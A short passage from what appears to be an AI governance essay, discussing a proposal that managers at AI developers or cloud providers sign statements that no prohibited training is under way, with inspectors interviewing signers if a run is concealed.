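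Scher also proposes that five or more people from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way or planned. The proposal is meant for AI developers, but a regulator could ask the same of a cloud provider's billing, capacity, network and repair managers. Each manager would then have a reason to check their own records before signing, and perhaps to ask the others about theirs, which their ordinary work doesn't require. If the government wanted the training run hidden, they might all sign anyway, but an inspector could then interview each of them separately about the false statement.
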